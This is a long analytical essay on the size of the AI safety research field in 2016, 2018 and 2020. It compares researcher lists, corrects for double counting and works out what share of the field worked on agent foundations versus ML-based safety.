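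Rohin Shah's review of alignment work from 2019, with some from 2018, gives a rough picture of what people wrote about. He chose from about 500 articles and linked to more than 300. Of about ten technical topics in his summary, two are close to agent foundations, namely agency and optimisation, and decision theory. The others include value learning, robustness, interpretability, limiting a system's impact, and supervising systems more capable than people.

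Shah's choices may overstate agent foundations in some ways and understate it in others. He favoured articles with a conceptual insight over papers that improved a measurement, which should increase the share of agent foundations work. He also barely covered several large ML subjects, including adversarial examples, where tiny changes to an image make a classifier mislabel it. But he admitted that he had not followed decision theory closely, so his short treatment of it is weak evidence of how much work existed. Topics also differ in size, so an agenda with two of ten topics need not have a fifth of the researchers.

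ML-based safety did not attract many researchers before 2020 either. David Krueger, the professor whose memoir dates the surge in pragmatic safety research to 2020, recalled in 2026 a phase when students wanted to work on alignment but their professors called it a waste of time. He had that conversation about half a dozen times at every AI conference he attended. He was surprised that so few AI researchers had taken up the subject out of curiosity, since its foundational problems were the kind scientists usually love. He thought the practical value of alignment methods for large language models attracted most of those who eventually joined the field.

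## Combining lists without counting people twice

Safety researchers' names are spread across staff pages, papers and forums, and many appear in more than one place. In July 2020, Leech gave the sizes of four lists of names in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, to suggest how many people in the effective altruism movement worked on safety. He said the lists overlapped, but he did not merge them.

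| List | Size | How a person gets onto it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Forum authors since late 2018 | 94, of whom Leech knew 37 to be full-time | publishing a post |
| Authors in Larks's review of 2019 | about 110 | publishing research that Larks reviewed |
| 80,000 Hours' AI safety Google group | about 400 | joining |
| Issa Rice's AI Watch database | 778 | holding a post at a listed organisation, or writing publicly about AI safety |

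### What each list records

The Alignment Forum opened in October 2018. Habryka (2018) explained in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that it would replace the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which MIRI had run for two years, and that the developers would import all of the older site's content. They also wanted to attract other researchers, and in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* they described agent foundations as one paradigm whose researchers needed to be in touch with those in others. The people they invited seem to have been interested in more than one paradigm. In a survey with 34 responses, theory of the kind done at MIRI or CHAI scored 4.4 out of 5 for interest, and machine-learning work of the kind done at OpenAI or DeepMind scored 4.2.

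Alignment Forum authors still leaned towards theory. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, a 2022 analysis of papers and posts, found that most work on what it called "alignment foundations" appeared there, and that comparatively few researchers produced it. A list of forum authors therefore probably includes nearly everyone who worked publicly on agent foundations, but only some of the ML researchers, who could publish at conferences instead.

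People did not need a research job to post on the forum. One day during the beta test, there was a surge of posts because participants in MIRI's summer programme had spent the day writing up their ideas. This was shortly before the period Leech counted, but the organisers were considering more such days.

Most forum authors also post rarely. McAleese found that the number of authors with X posts in a six-month period in 2022 was roughly C/X^2.3, where C is the number with exactly one post. Under this formula, 70 percent of authors have only one post. Of the 94 people on Leech's list, about 66 would have one post and 28 would have more. Leech knew that 37 people on the list were full-time researchers, so at least nine of them would have posted only once. Requiring two posts would exclude them. Leech's period was longer than McAleese's, so the true share of one-time authors on his list was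 probably lower.

Larks is the username of a writer who reviewed each year's safety research for donors from 2016. Leech counted about 50 paper-sized pieces of work in the 2019 review. They had 110 authors, more than two per piece, so many authors may have contributed to only one. Experimental papers usually have more authors than theoretical ones, which probably makes ML-based safety look larger on this list. The review also covered papers on economic growth and contract law, and it is unclear whether Leech included their authors.

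The Google group is the least useful of the four for this purpose, because membership shows only an interest in the subject, and that interest could be in either agenda.

Rice began developing AI Watch in October 2017 and had no firm criteria for inclusion. He looked for original public work on AI safety, but set a fairly low bar, such as a couple of blog posts. He also added people in general jobs such as office management. If an organisation dealt with several catastrophic risks or was trying to build AGI, he tried to add only its safety staff, but added everyone if he could not tell who worked on safety. Leech warned that the 778 people included many who were inactive and many who worked on existential risk in general, and that the last big update had been in 2018.

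Because of these rules, an unfiltered count from AI Watch probably overstates agent foundations. MIRI worked only on AI safety, so the list would include its administrators, while for a company whose safety team Rice could identify, it would include only that team. Filtering by job title would remove some of this bias. Companies where he could not identify the team would have the opposite effect.

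### The arithmetic of overlap

The number of distinct people on two lists is the sum of the lists' lengths minus the number of people on both. There are 94 forum authors and 110 authors in Larks's review, so the combined total is between 110, if every forum author is also in Larks's review, and 204, if none is.

Adding the other two lists makes the range much wider. The four lists together contain at least 778 people, which is the total if everyone on the shorter lists is also in AI Watch, and at most 1,382. Neither figure is much use for estimating the number of full-time researchers.

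The overlap can also give a rough estimate of how many people are on neither list. Ecologists use this kind of method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. If the lists are independent samples of the same field, the field has about 94 × 110 / k people, where k is the number on both lists. With an invented overlap of 60, that gives about 172 people, of whom 144 are on at least one list and 28 are on neither.

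These two lists are not independent. Larks reviewed forum posts as well as papers, so people who posted on the forum were more likely than others to be in the review. This increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out anyone who published nothing, because they could not appear on either list.

Someone with both sets of names could compare the 94 people on one list with the 110 on the other in an afternoon, so there is no need to guess the overlap. Finding out who worked full-time would probably take longer.

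Leech also made a top-down estimate, which largely avoids double counting because it starts from a total that includes each person once. He took the size of the whole effective altruism movement and multiplied it by the share interested in AI risk, the share working on it directly, and the share of their time they gave to it. But the result depends on these percentages, and Leech noted that the movement's safety work involved many hobbyists.

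### One row per person

A count from names should have one row for each person, with these columns:

1. A single name, with any other spellings and usernames beside it.
2. One main employer, which is the place where the person spends most of their research time. Other affiliations go in a notes column and add nothing to the total.
3. The dates when the person started and left each post.
4. The share of working time spent on technical safety research.
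5. The agenda, or a split between agendas.

A headcount for a given date is the number of people listed as holding a post on that date. A year's full-time equivalents (FTE) are calculated by multiplying each person's share of time by the fraction of the year they worked, then adding the results. Someone who worked full-time at MIRI until the end of April 2017 and full-time at DeepMind from the start of July counts as one DeepMind researcher in a December headcount and as 0.83 FTE for the year, a third at MIRI and half at DeepMind. Adding up everyone who worked at each organisation during 2017 would count that person twice.

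Four researchers show how easily this can happen.

| Person | Main employer in mid-2017 | Entry elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | OpenAI | Google Brain, as an author in 2016 |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI | Future of Life Institute grant in his own name |
| Jan Leike | DeepMind | FHI research associate in 2016 |
| Stuart Armstrong | FHI | MIRI research associate |

Anyone who combined these sources without checking names would count eight people. The duplicates would also change the split between agendas, because Armstrong's second entry would add one to the count for agent foundations and Amodei's would add one to ML-based safety.

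Someone whose name is written differently on two lists can be counted twice. MIRI's publications give Fallenstein's first name as both Benja and Benya. Krakovna is Viktoriya in one news report and Victoria in Leech's essay, and a comment on McAleese's post misspells the surname as "Kraknova". Usernames are harder to match. Two prominent Alignment Forum authors in 2022, for example, were janus and nostalgebraist.

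Rice's instructions for contributors to AI Watch deal with some of these problems. Contributors use a person's newest name and look for old staff pages in the Wayback Machine, an archive of past versions of websites. The instructions also include database searches for likely errors. One finds people at the same organisation with the same surname, which catches "Alex Ray" and "Alexander Ray". Another finds posts entered twice. A third finds people with two open posts at one organisation, which usually means an end date is missing.

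All of these searches look within a single organisation. They would miss someone who moved from MIRI to DeepMind but whose MIRI entry has no end date, and that person would appear as a current employee of both. Hilton's total could contain this error because he estimated the staff of each organisation in AI Watch separately and then added the results. Searching for anyone with posts at two organisations and no end date for either would find such people, along with a few who really do hold two jobs. Rice also acknowledged that he had not added many start and end dates because they were hard to find. Without them, nobody can use the database to reconstruct the field in 2016.

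### Errors that readers found

McAleese's 2022 estimate is an example of how people get counted twice and how a reader can find the duplicates. The original table in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* had a row for the Alignment Forum as well as rows for employers. A reader commented that most forum authors were not independent, and checked who had written that year's top posts. Christiano worked at the Alignment Research Center, Yudkowsky at MIRI, Krakovna at DeepMind and janus at Conjecture, a start-up. The reader concluded that McAleese had counted four or five of the top authors twice.

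McAleese first tried to avoid double-counting by subtracting LessWrong users who also had Alignment Forum accounts. This removed the overlap between the two websites but not the overlap between the Alignment Forum and the employers. He then rebuilt the row name by name.

The forum's row did not shrink when McAleese removed duplicates. The rebuilt row has 80 people, while a table he used to model the field's growth still gives 50, probably his original figure. He also merged the row with a separate one for other people, which added students and trainees. Because he made both changes at once, it is impossible to tell how many duplicates there were.

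Another reader pointed out that Andrew Critch, listed as a researcher at CHAI, was also one of the two people at a new company called Encultured AI. The same reader doubted that MIRI had 15 full-time researchers. McAleese checked its website, found one leader and nine research staff, and reduced the figure to 10. He removed Google Brain and Meta because he had very little information about them. Both are ML employers, so the ML count omits any safety researchers they had.

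Leech's own count for 2020 drew similar criticism two years later. After tlevin (2022) estimated the size of the field in *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research*, a commenter compared Leech's figures with staff pages.

| Organisation | Leech, 2020 | Commenter, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 40 | 9 research staff |
| CHAI | 41 | 24 staff, including visiting fellows and assistants |
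| FHI | 34 | 4 in the AI safety research group |

Leech's total for CHAI, FHI and MIRI is 115, about three times the commenter's. Much of the gap comes from what each counted. Leech included strategy and policy researchers, who he thought made up about half the field in 2020, and doctoral students at CHAI. He also counted participants in FHI's training programme for researchers, which did not grow as he had expected. For MIRI, he relied on a manual count and on well-connected people who told him it had many more staff than its website showed.

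The two-year gap also matters, because Leech thought that FHI and MIRI had both "suffered a bit" since his count, and some of MIRI's researchers were leaving at the end of 2020. In February 2020, MIRI expected to have 20 research staff. Leech's 40 is twice that and the commenter's 9 is less than half of it, so neither is a good estimate of MIRI's researchers in 2020. Leech probably included interns, associates or support staff. His figure for CHAI is better, since it is close to the centre's own list for that year.

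### People missing from the lists

People who published nothing are the hardest to count. MIRI had 19 research staff at the end of 2019, but only about half a dozen people, not all of them on its staff, were working publicly on agent foundations in 2020. A list of authors would miss most of the others and so understate MIRI's size, which partly offsets the Alignment Forum's bias towards agent foundations. Leech noted that his count of about 50 pieces of work from Larks's review also left out MIRI's private research.

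Even researchers who publish can be easy to miss. *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), an analysis of the field's publications, found that most researchers had fewer than five articles. A search limited to one year would miss anyone who published nothing that year.

Rice wrote that AI Watch covered the main organisations, so the missing people were mostly individual researchers, former staff and interns. A reader of McAleese's post checked AI Watch in 2022 and found no entry for the independent researcher John Wentworth, the Alignment Research Center or Conjecture. Both organisations started after 2020, so of these three omissions only Wentworth's affects the counts for earlier years, and it makes agent foundations look slightly smaller than it was.

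People without a recognised affiliation are missing on the ML side too. A doctoral student who worked on robustness, never posted on the forum and had a supervisor outside the safety community would appear on none of Leech's lists, except perhaps the Google group. How many such students to count depends on whether safety researchers are defined by their aims or by the content of their work.

In *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working*, Hilton hoped that the mistakes in his estimate would roughly cancel out. This is reasonable for a total, but a split by agenda is accurate only if the errors cancel within each agenda. Suppose a count includes five MIRI researchers twice, because they also post on the forum, and misses five engineers at OpenAI. The total would be correct, but the difference between the two agendas would be wrong by ten people, more than MIRI's whole research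 team at the end of 2016.

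## Rebuilding the split for 2016, 2018 and 2020

The share of agent foundations is the number of people working on it divided by the number doing any technical safety research. The first number depends mostly on how MIRI's staff spent their time, and the second on which people outside MIRI count as safety researchers. The rest of the field includes more than ML-based safety. Seb Farquhar called academic safety research "very diverse" in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, and a few people outside MIRI worked on mathematical theory. So if agent foundations had 40 percent of the field, ML-based safety had at most 60 percent.

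### The end of 2016

The simplest estimate uses Farquhar's figures for named groups, which are 7 researchers at MIRI and a combined 3.5 to 7 full-time equivalents (FTEs) at DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain, depending on how one reads his sentence about the last two. If all seven people at MIRI worked on agent foundations, that agenda's share of the total was between 50 percent (7/14) and 67 percent (7/10.5). Counting Eliezer Yudkowsky as half a researcher, to allow for his other writing, lowers both figures by about two points.

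MIRI (2016) assigned half of the team to the machine-learning agenda in an online discussion that October. Doing the same here moves 3.5 people to that side of the split, which fits the three researchers on that agenda plus half of Ryan Carey's time. The total stays the same, and the share falls by half, to between 25 and 33 percent.

The true figure is probably between these two cases. The three researchers seem to have given the ML agenda between 0.75 and 2.25 FTE, which puts agent foundations at 34 to 60 percent. Someone who divides the field into theory and experiment has reason to prefer the higher case, because Nate Soares said in the same discussion that the new agenda's methods still had "a MIRI-ish character".

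The share falls as the count includes more of the field. Adding two technical researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) changes it little, especially if Stuart Armstrong counts as half in each category. Adding the academics with Future of Life Institute grants lowers it much more, because their roughly 22 technical teams add between 5.5 and 22 FTE.

| Groups included | Total FTE | Share if all of MIRI counts | Share if half of MIRI counts |
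|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI, Google Brain | 10.5–14 | 50–67% | 25–33% |
| The same, plus FHI | 12.5–16 | 47–60% | 25–32% |
| The same, plus academics at a quarter FTE per team | 18–21.5 | 35–42% | 19–22% |
| The same, plus academics at one FTE per team | 34.5–38 | 20–22% | 11–12% |

The last two rows count all the academics as working on something other than agent foundations, which is nearly right, though Ramana Kumar's grant was for work close to MIRI's. They also count MIRI's grant and Paul Christiano's as separate teams, but removing both would cut the academic total by less than a tenth.

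A count that includes part-time academics should also include MIRI's research associates. If five of them, excluding Armstrong, each gave a quarter of their time, agent foundations would gain 1.25 FTE and its share would rise by three or four percentage points in the last two rows.

Counting in December has the opposite effect, because DeepMind hired late in the year and the companies therefore look larger than they were for most of it. If DeepMind averaged one FTE over the year, the three companies had 1.5 to 4 in total. MIRI had about 6.3, since six people worked all year and Carey joined in September. Agent foundations would then account for 61 to 81 percent of the year's work at the named groups. Most safety researchers at these four organisations may therefore have worked on agent foundations in 2016, even if most in the whole field did not.

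### September 2018

The forum discussion *How much funding and researchers were in AI and AI safety* is the source of the best figure for 2018, the spreadsheet total of 37 researchers with a safety focus outside MIRI. If MIRI had m researchers and all of them worked on agent foundations, the share was

m / (37 + m)

The best estimate of m is 13, since MIRI (2018) had reported only two additions by late November. That gives 13/50, or 26 percent. Near that value, each extra person at MIRI adds about 1.5 percentage points. The outer limits for m are 10 and 20, because 10 would mean that MIRI had shrunk since the end of 2017, during a recruitment drive, and MIRI did not reach 20 until February 2020.

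Including the spreadsheet's 38 part-timers lowers the share by an amount that depends on how much of their week they gave.

| MIRI researchers (m) | Full-time people only | Part-timers at a quarter | Part-timers at half | Everyone counted as one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 18% | 15% | 12% |
| 13 | 26% | 22% | 19% | 15% |
| 20 | 35% | 30% | 26% | 21% |

The formula counts none of the 37 as working on agent foundations, but they could include Armstrong or an independent theorist, as well as people whose work was neither agent foundations nor ML. If three of the 37 worked on agent foundations, the share with m at 13 would be 16/50, or 32 percent. Reclassifying one person adds two points, more than adding a person to MIRI does, because it leaves the total unchanged.

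The spreadsheet's threshold of PhD-level training causes an error in the opposite direction. MIRI told applicants they did not need a doctorate or any research experience, and one of its two recruits that summer had a bachelor's degree in computer engineering, according to MIRI (2018). A fair comparison would apply the same threshold on both sides. If four of the 13 fell below it (a hypothetical number), the share would drop to 9/46, or 20 percent.

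It is also doubtful that all 13 worked on agent foundations. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) described agent foundations as only one major focus, alongside the undisclosed projects. MIRI was recruiting engineers for those projects through workshops, and was hiring for agent foundations "at a much slower pace". The "half" from 2016 no longer applies, because MIRI had cancelled the ML agenda by then, according to the wiki page *Agent foundations*.

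Only four of MIRI's staff were working publicly on agent foundations: Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Counting just them, agent foundations made up 4/50, or 8 percent, of the field, and the other nine people at MIRI formed a separate category of 18 percent. The two kinds of work overlapped even inside MIRI. While concentrating on the new projects, Soares came across a solution to the original version of an agent foundations problem called tiling agents, which asks how an agent can trust the successors it builds.

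MIRI's leaders would also have objected to the denominator. They believed that a large majority of the research people did worldwide because of worries about AGI was outreach and field-building, including some technical work by researchers who chose their problems partly to draw others into the field. They named Christiano at OpenAI as an exception. If only a third of the 37, or about 12 people, were working directly on the core problems, MIRI's 13 would have been just over half of the total. MIRI had an obvious interest in this view, and nobody else seems to have counted the field that way in 2018. It would be hard to do so fairly, because the counter would need to know why each person chose a problem.

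### 2020

There is no reliable percentage for 2020 because the sizes of the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI are unknown and MIRI did not disclose most of its research. The figures give only an upper and a lower bound.

The upper bound on the numerator starts from the team of 20 that MIRI (2019) expected to have by February 2020. Two of them should be excluded. Evan Hubinger planned to work on inner alignment, the problem of ensuring that a trained system does not learn goals different from the ones its training rewarded, and he was studying it for Christiano's amplification method. Edward Kmett helped with MIRI's engineering, but his own project was to improve programming languages so that programs could be both efficient and highly reliable, which is neither agent foundations nor ML safety. Adding Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, who worked on agent foundations from outside the staff, brings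 the number back to 20.

The lower bound is the six people who worked publicly on agent foundations, the four from 2018 plus Kosoy and Appel. The true number is probably higher, because MIRI kept private most of its smaller research programmes as well as its largest one, and some of that undisclosed research may have been agent foundations in the ordinary sense.

The possible estimates of the whole field's size are Vox's figure of about 50, the 62 implied by Benjamin Todd's growth rate, and Hogarth and Benaich's upper limit of 100 for the following year.

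| Size of the field | Share with 6 people | Share with 20 people |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12% | 40% |
| 62 | 10% | 32% |
| 100 | 6% | 20% |

A total of 50 looks too small. MIRI's 20 and an estimated 12 to 16 FTE at the Berkeley branch of CHAI add up to 32 to 36, which leaves at most 18 people for DeepMind, OpenAI, FHI, Ought and everyone working independently. Todd's rate leaves 26 to 30 for them, which is more believable. If 50 is ruled out, the range is 6 to 32 percent. Adding academics who did not call their work AI safety would lower both ends.

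Exact staff lists from the companies would not settle MIRI's share, because for any given total that share is more than three times as large with 20 people as with six, and only MIRI could say where the other 14 belong. The upper bound of 20 also applies only to the early part of the year, because some staff were leaving by December.

The 32 percent for 2020 is higher than the 26 percent for 2018, but this is not evidence that agent foundations' share was growing. The total of 62 is only an interpolation, and MIRI's growth between 2018 and 2020 was mostly in undisclosed research.

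### Projecting later tables backwards

It is tempting to avoid all this by taking a later table of organisations and working back to earlier years. Stephen McAleese did so in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*. He assumed that each organisation had no researchers in its founding year and then grew in a straight line to its size in 2022. An organisation founded in year f with N researchers in 2022 would have had

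N × (year − f) / (2022 − f)

MIRI, with a founding year of 2000 and 15 researchers in 2022, gets 15 × 16/22, or about 11, for 2016. DeepMind, with 20 researchers and a founding year of 2012 in his table, gets 20 × 4/10, or 8. Running the rest of the table through the same formula gives these numbers:

| Group | 2016 | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 11 | 12 | 14 |
| DeepMind | 8 | 12 | 16 |
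| OpenAI | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| CHAI | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| FHI | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Groups of Jacob Steinhardt and David Krueger | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Alignment Forum authors | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Total | 25 | 54 | 107 |
| MIRI's share | 43% | 23% | 13% |

The 2016 figures for MIRI and DeepMind are both too high, compared with Farquhar's 7 for MIRI and 3 to 4 for DeepMind. The errors partly cancel in MIRI's share of the total for MIRI, DeepMind and OpenAI, which is 58 percent, in the middle of the 50 to 67 percent range from Farquhar's figures. For 2018, the formula is surprisingly close to the other sources. It gives 12 people at MIRI, 10 at CHAI and 54 in total, while the other sources give about 13, 8 to 11 and 50.

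The agreement is mostly luck, because the formula does badly in other years. MIRI began 2014 with one full-time technical researcher, but the formula gives between nine and ten. For 2020 it gives 14, when MIRI had about 20, because a straight line cannot fit growth followed by decline. With McAleese's corrected figure of 10 for MIRI in 2022, the formula gives 7.3 for 2016, which is almost exactly right, and 9.1 for 2020, which is much further off than 14.

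McAleese's update, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, uses an even simpler rule. It gives each organisation its recent size in every year since its founding, so DeepMind has 30 safety researchers from 2010 onwards. Organisations dated 2020 or earlier have 154 FTE in the table, of which 12 (8 percent) are under agent foundations, 10 at MIRI and 2 at CORAL. The same rule gives 10 out of 108 for 2016 and 12 out of 134 for 2018, both 9 percent. The split between agendas hardly changes over the four years because the rule mostly applies 2025 sizes to earlier years.

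Some of the dates look wrong too. The table puts Krueger's group at Cambridge in 2016, although his position there was new in 2021. It also lists Truthful AI, Owain Evans's organisation, in 2016, when Evans was at Oxford. In these cases the date may be when the researcher began working on safety. The table also applies 2025 categories to earlier years. OpenAI appears under the safety of large language models for every year from 2016, although its best-known early safety experiment used a simulated robot.

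Readers noticed the problem from the totals. One who had been around in 2015 would have guessed at most 30 people that year, while the model had about 50. McAleese agreed that 50 was too high and suggested that it might be more realistic to start each organisation at one person and increase it steadily. Applying that rule to his 2025 table, and ending MIRI and FHI in 2024, when the table has them closing, gives a total of about 34 for 2016 instead of 108. MIRI then has 7 people, which is correct, and its share rises from 9 to 21 percent. DeepMind still has about 13, at least three times Farquhar's figure.

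McAleese's estimate of the number of technical researchers in 2016 rose from 25 in the 2022 version to 108 in the 2025 analysis. About nine tenths of this rise comes from the assumption of constant size, because with steady growth the total would only have reached 34. Newly found organisations can explain only a small part of it. Another reader pointed out that McAleese's estimates for past years kept rising, and suspected that he kept finding people who had already been working on safety for years. If that were the main cause, his estimate for 2025 would also be too low, perhaps by a factor of 1.5 to 2, and there would be reason to distrust Farquhar's small numbers as well.

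Publication counts are no better a basis for projection. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) found that the number of articles on the Alignment Forum and in preprints rose from fewer than 20 a year in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022. That is growth of at least 82 percent a year, while McAleese's 2022 model had the number of researchers growing at 28 percent a year. If the number of researchers had grown as fast as the number of articles, his estimate of 277 in 2022 would imply about 14 in 2017, less than half of Todd's estimate of 30 for that year. Each researcher was probably writing more, and the forum gave them a place to post work that would once have stayed in email or private documents.

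### Which choices move the share most

Changing one choice at a time shows the effect of each. The starting point for 2016 is MIRI's 7 against 5.25 FTE at the companies (the middle of their range), or 57 percent. For 2018 it is 13 out of 50, or 26 percent, and for 2020 it is 20 out of 62, or 32 percent. Where a row compares two ends of a range, neither column is the starting point.

Moving half of MIRI to ML would lower the 2016 share of 57 percent by 28 points, and counting the academics at one FTE per team would lower it by 37. The two effects can't be added, since they total more than 57 points. Making both changes would lower the share to 10 percent.

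| Choice | Year | Share one way | Share the other way | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes from 2016 or from the 2025 table, for MIRI and the companies | 2016 | 57% | 18% | 39 |
| Leave out grant-funded academics, or count one FTE per team | 2016 | 57% | 20% | 37 |
| Count all of MIRI under agent foundations, or half | 2016 | 57% | 29% | 28 |
| Include MIRI's undisclosed work in agent foundations, or leave it out | 2020 | 32% | 10% | 22 |
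| Size of the whole field: 50 or 100 | 2020 | 40% | 20% | 20 |
| Include MIRI's undisclosed work in agent foundations, or leave it out | 2018 | 26% | 8% | 18 |
| Leave out grant-funded academics, or count a quarter FTE per team | 2016 | 57% | 39% | 18 |
| Company researchers: 3.5 or 7 FTE | 2016 | 67% | 50% | 17 |
| MIRI researchers: 20 or 10 | 2018 | 35% | 21% | 14 |
| Count staff in December, or work over the whole year | 2016 | 57% | 70% | 13 |
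| Leave out part-timers, or count them at half | 2018 | 26% | 19% | 7 |
| Count none of the 37 under agent foundations, or three | 2018 | 26% | 32% | 6 |
| Leave out FHI, or include it | 2016 | 57% | 53% | 4 |
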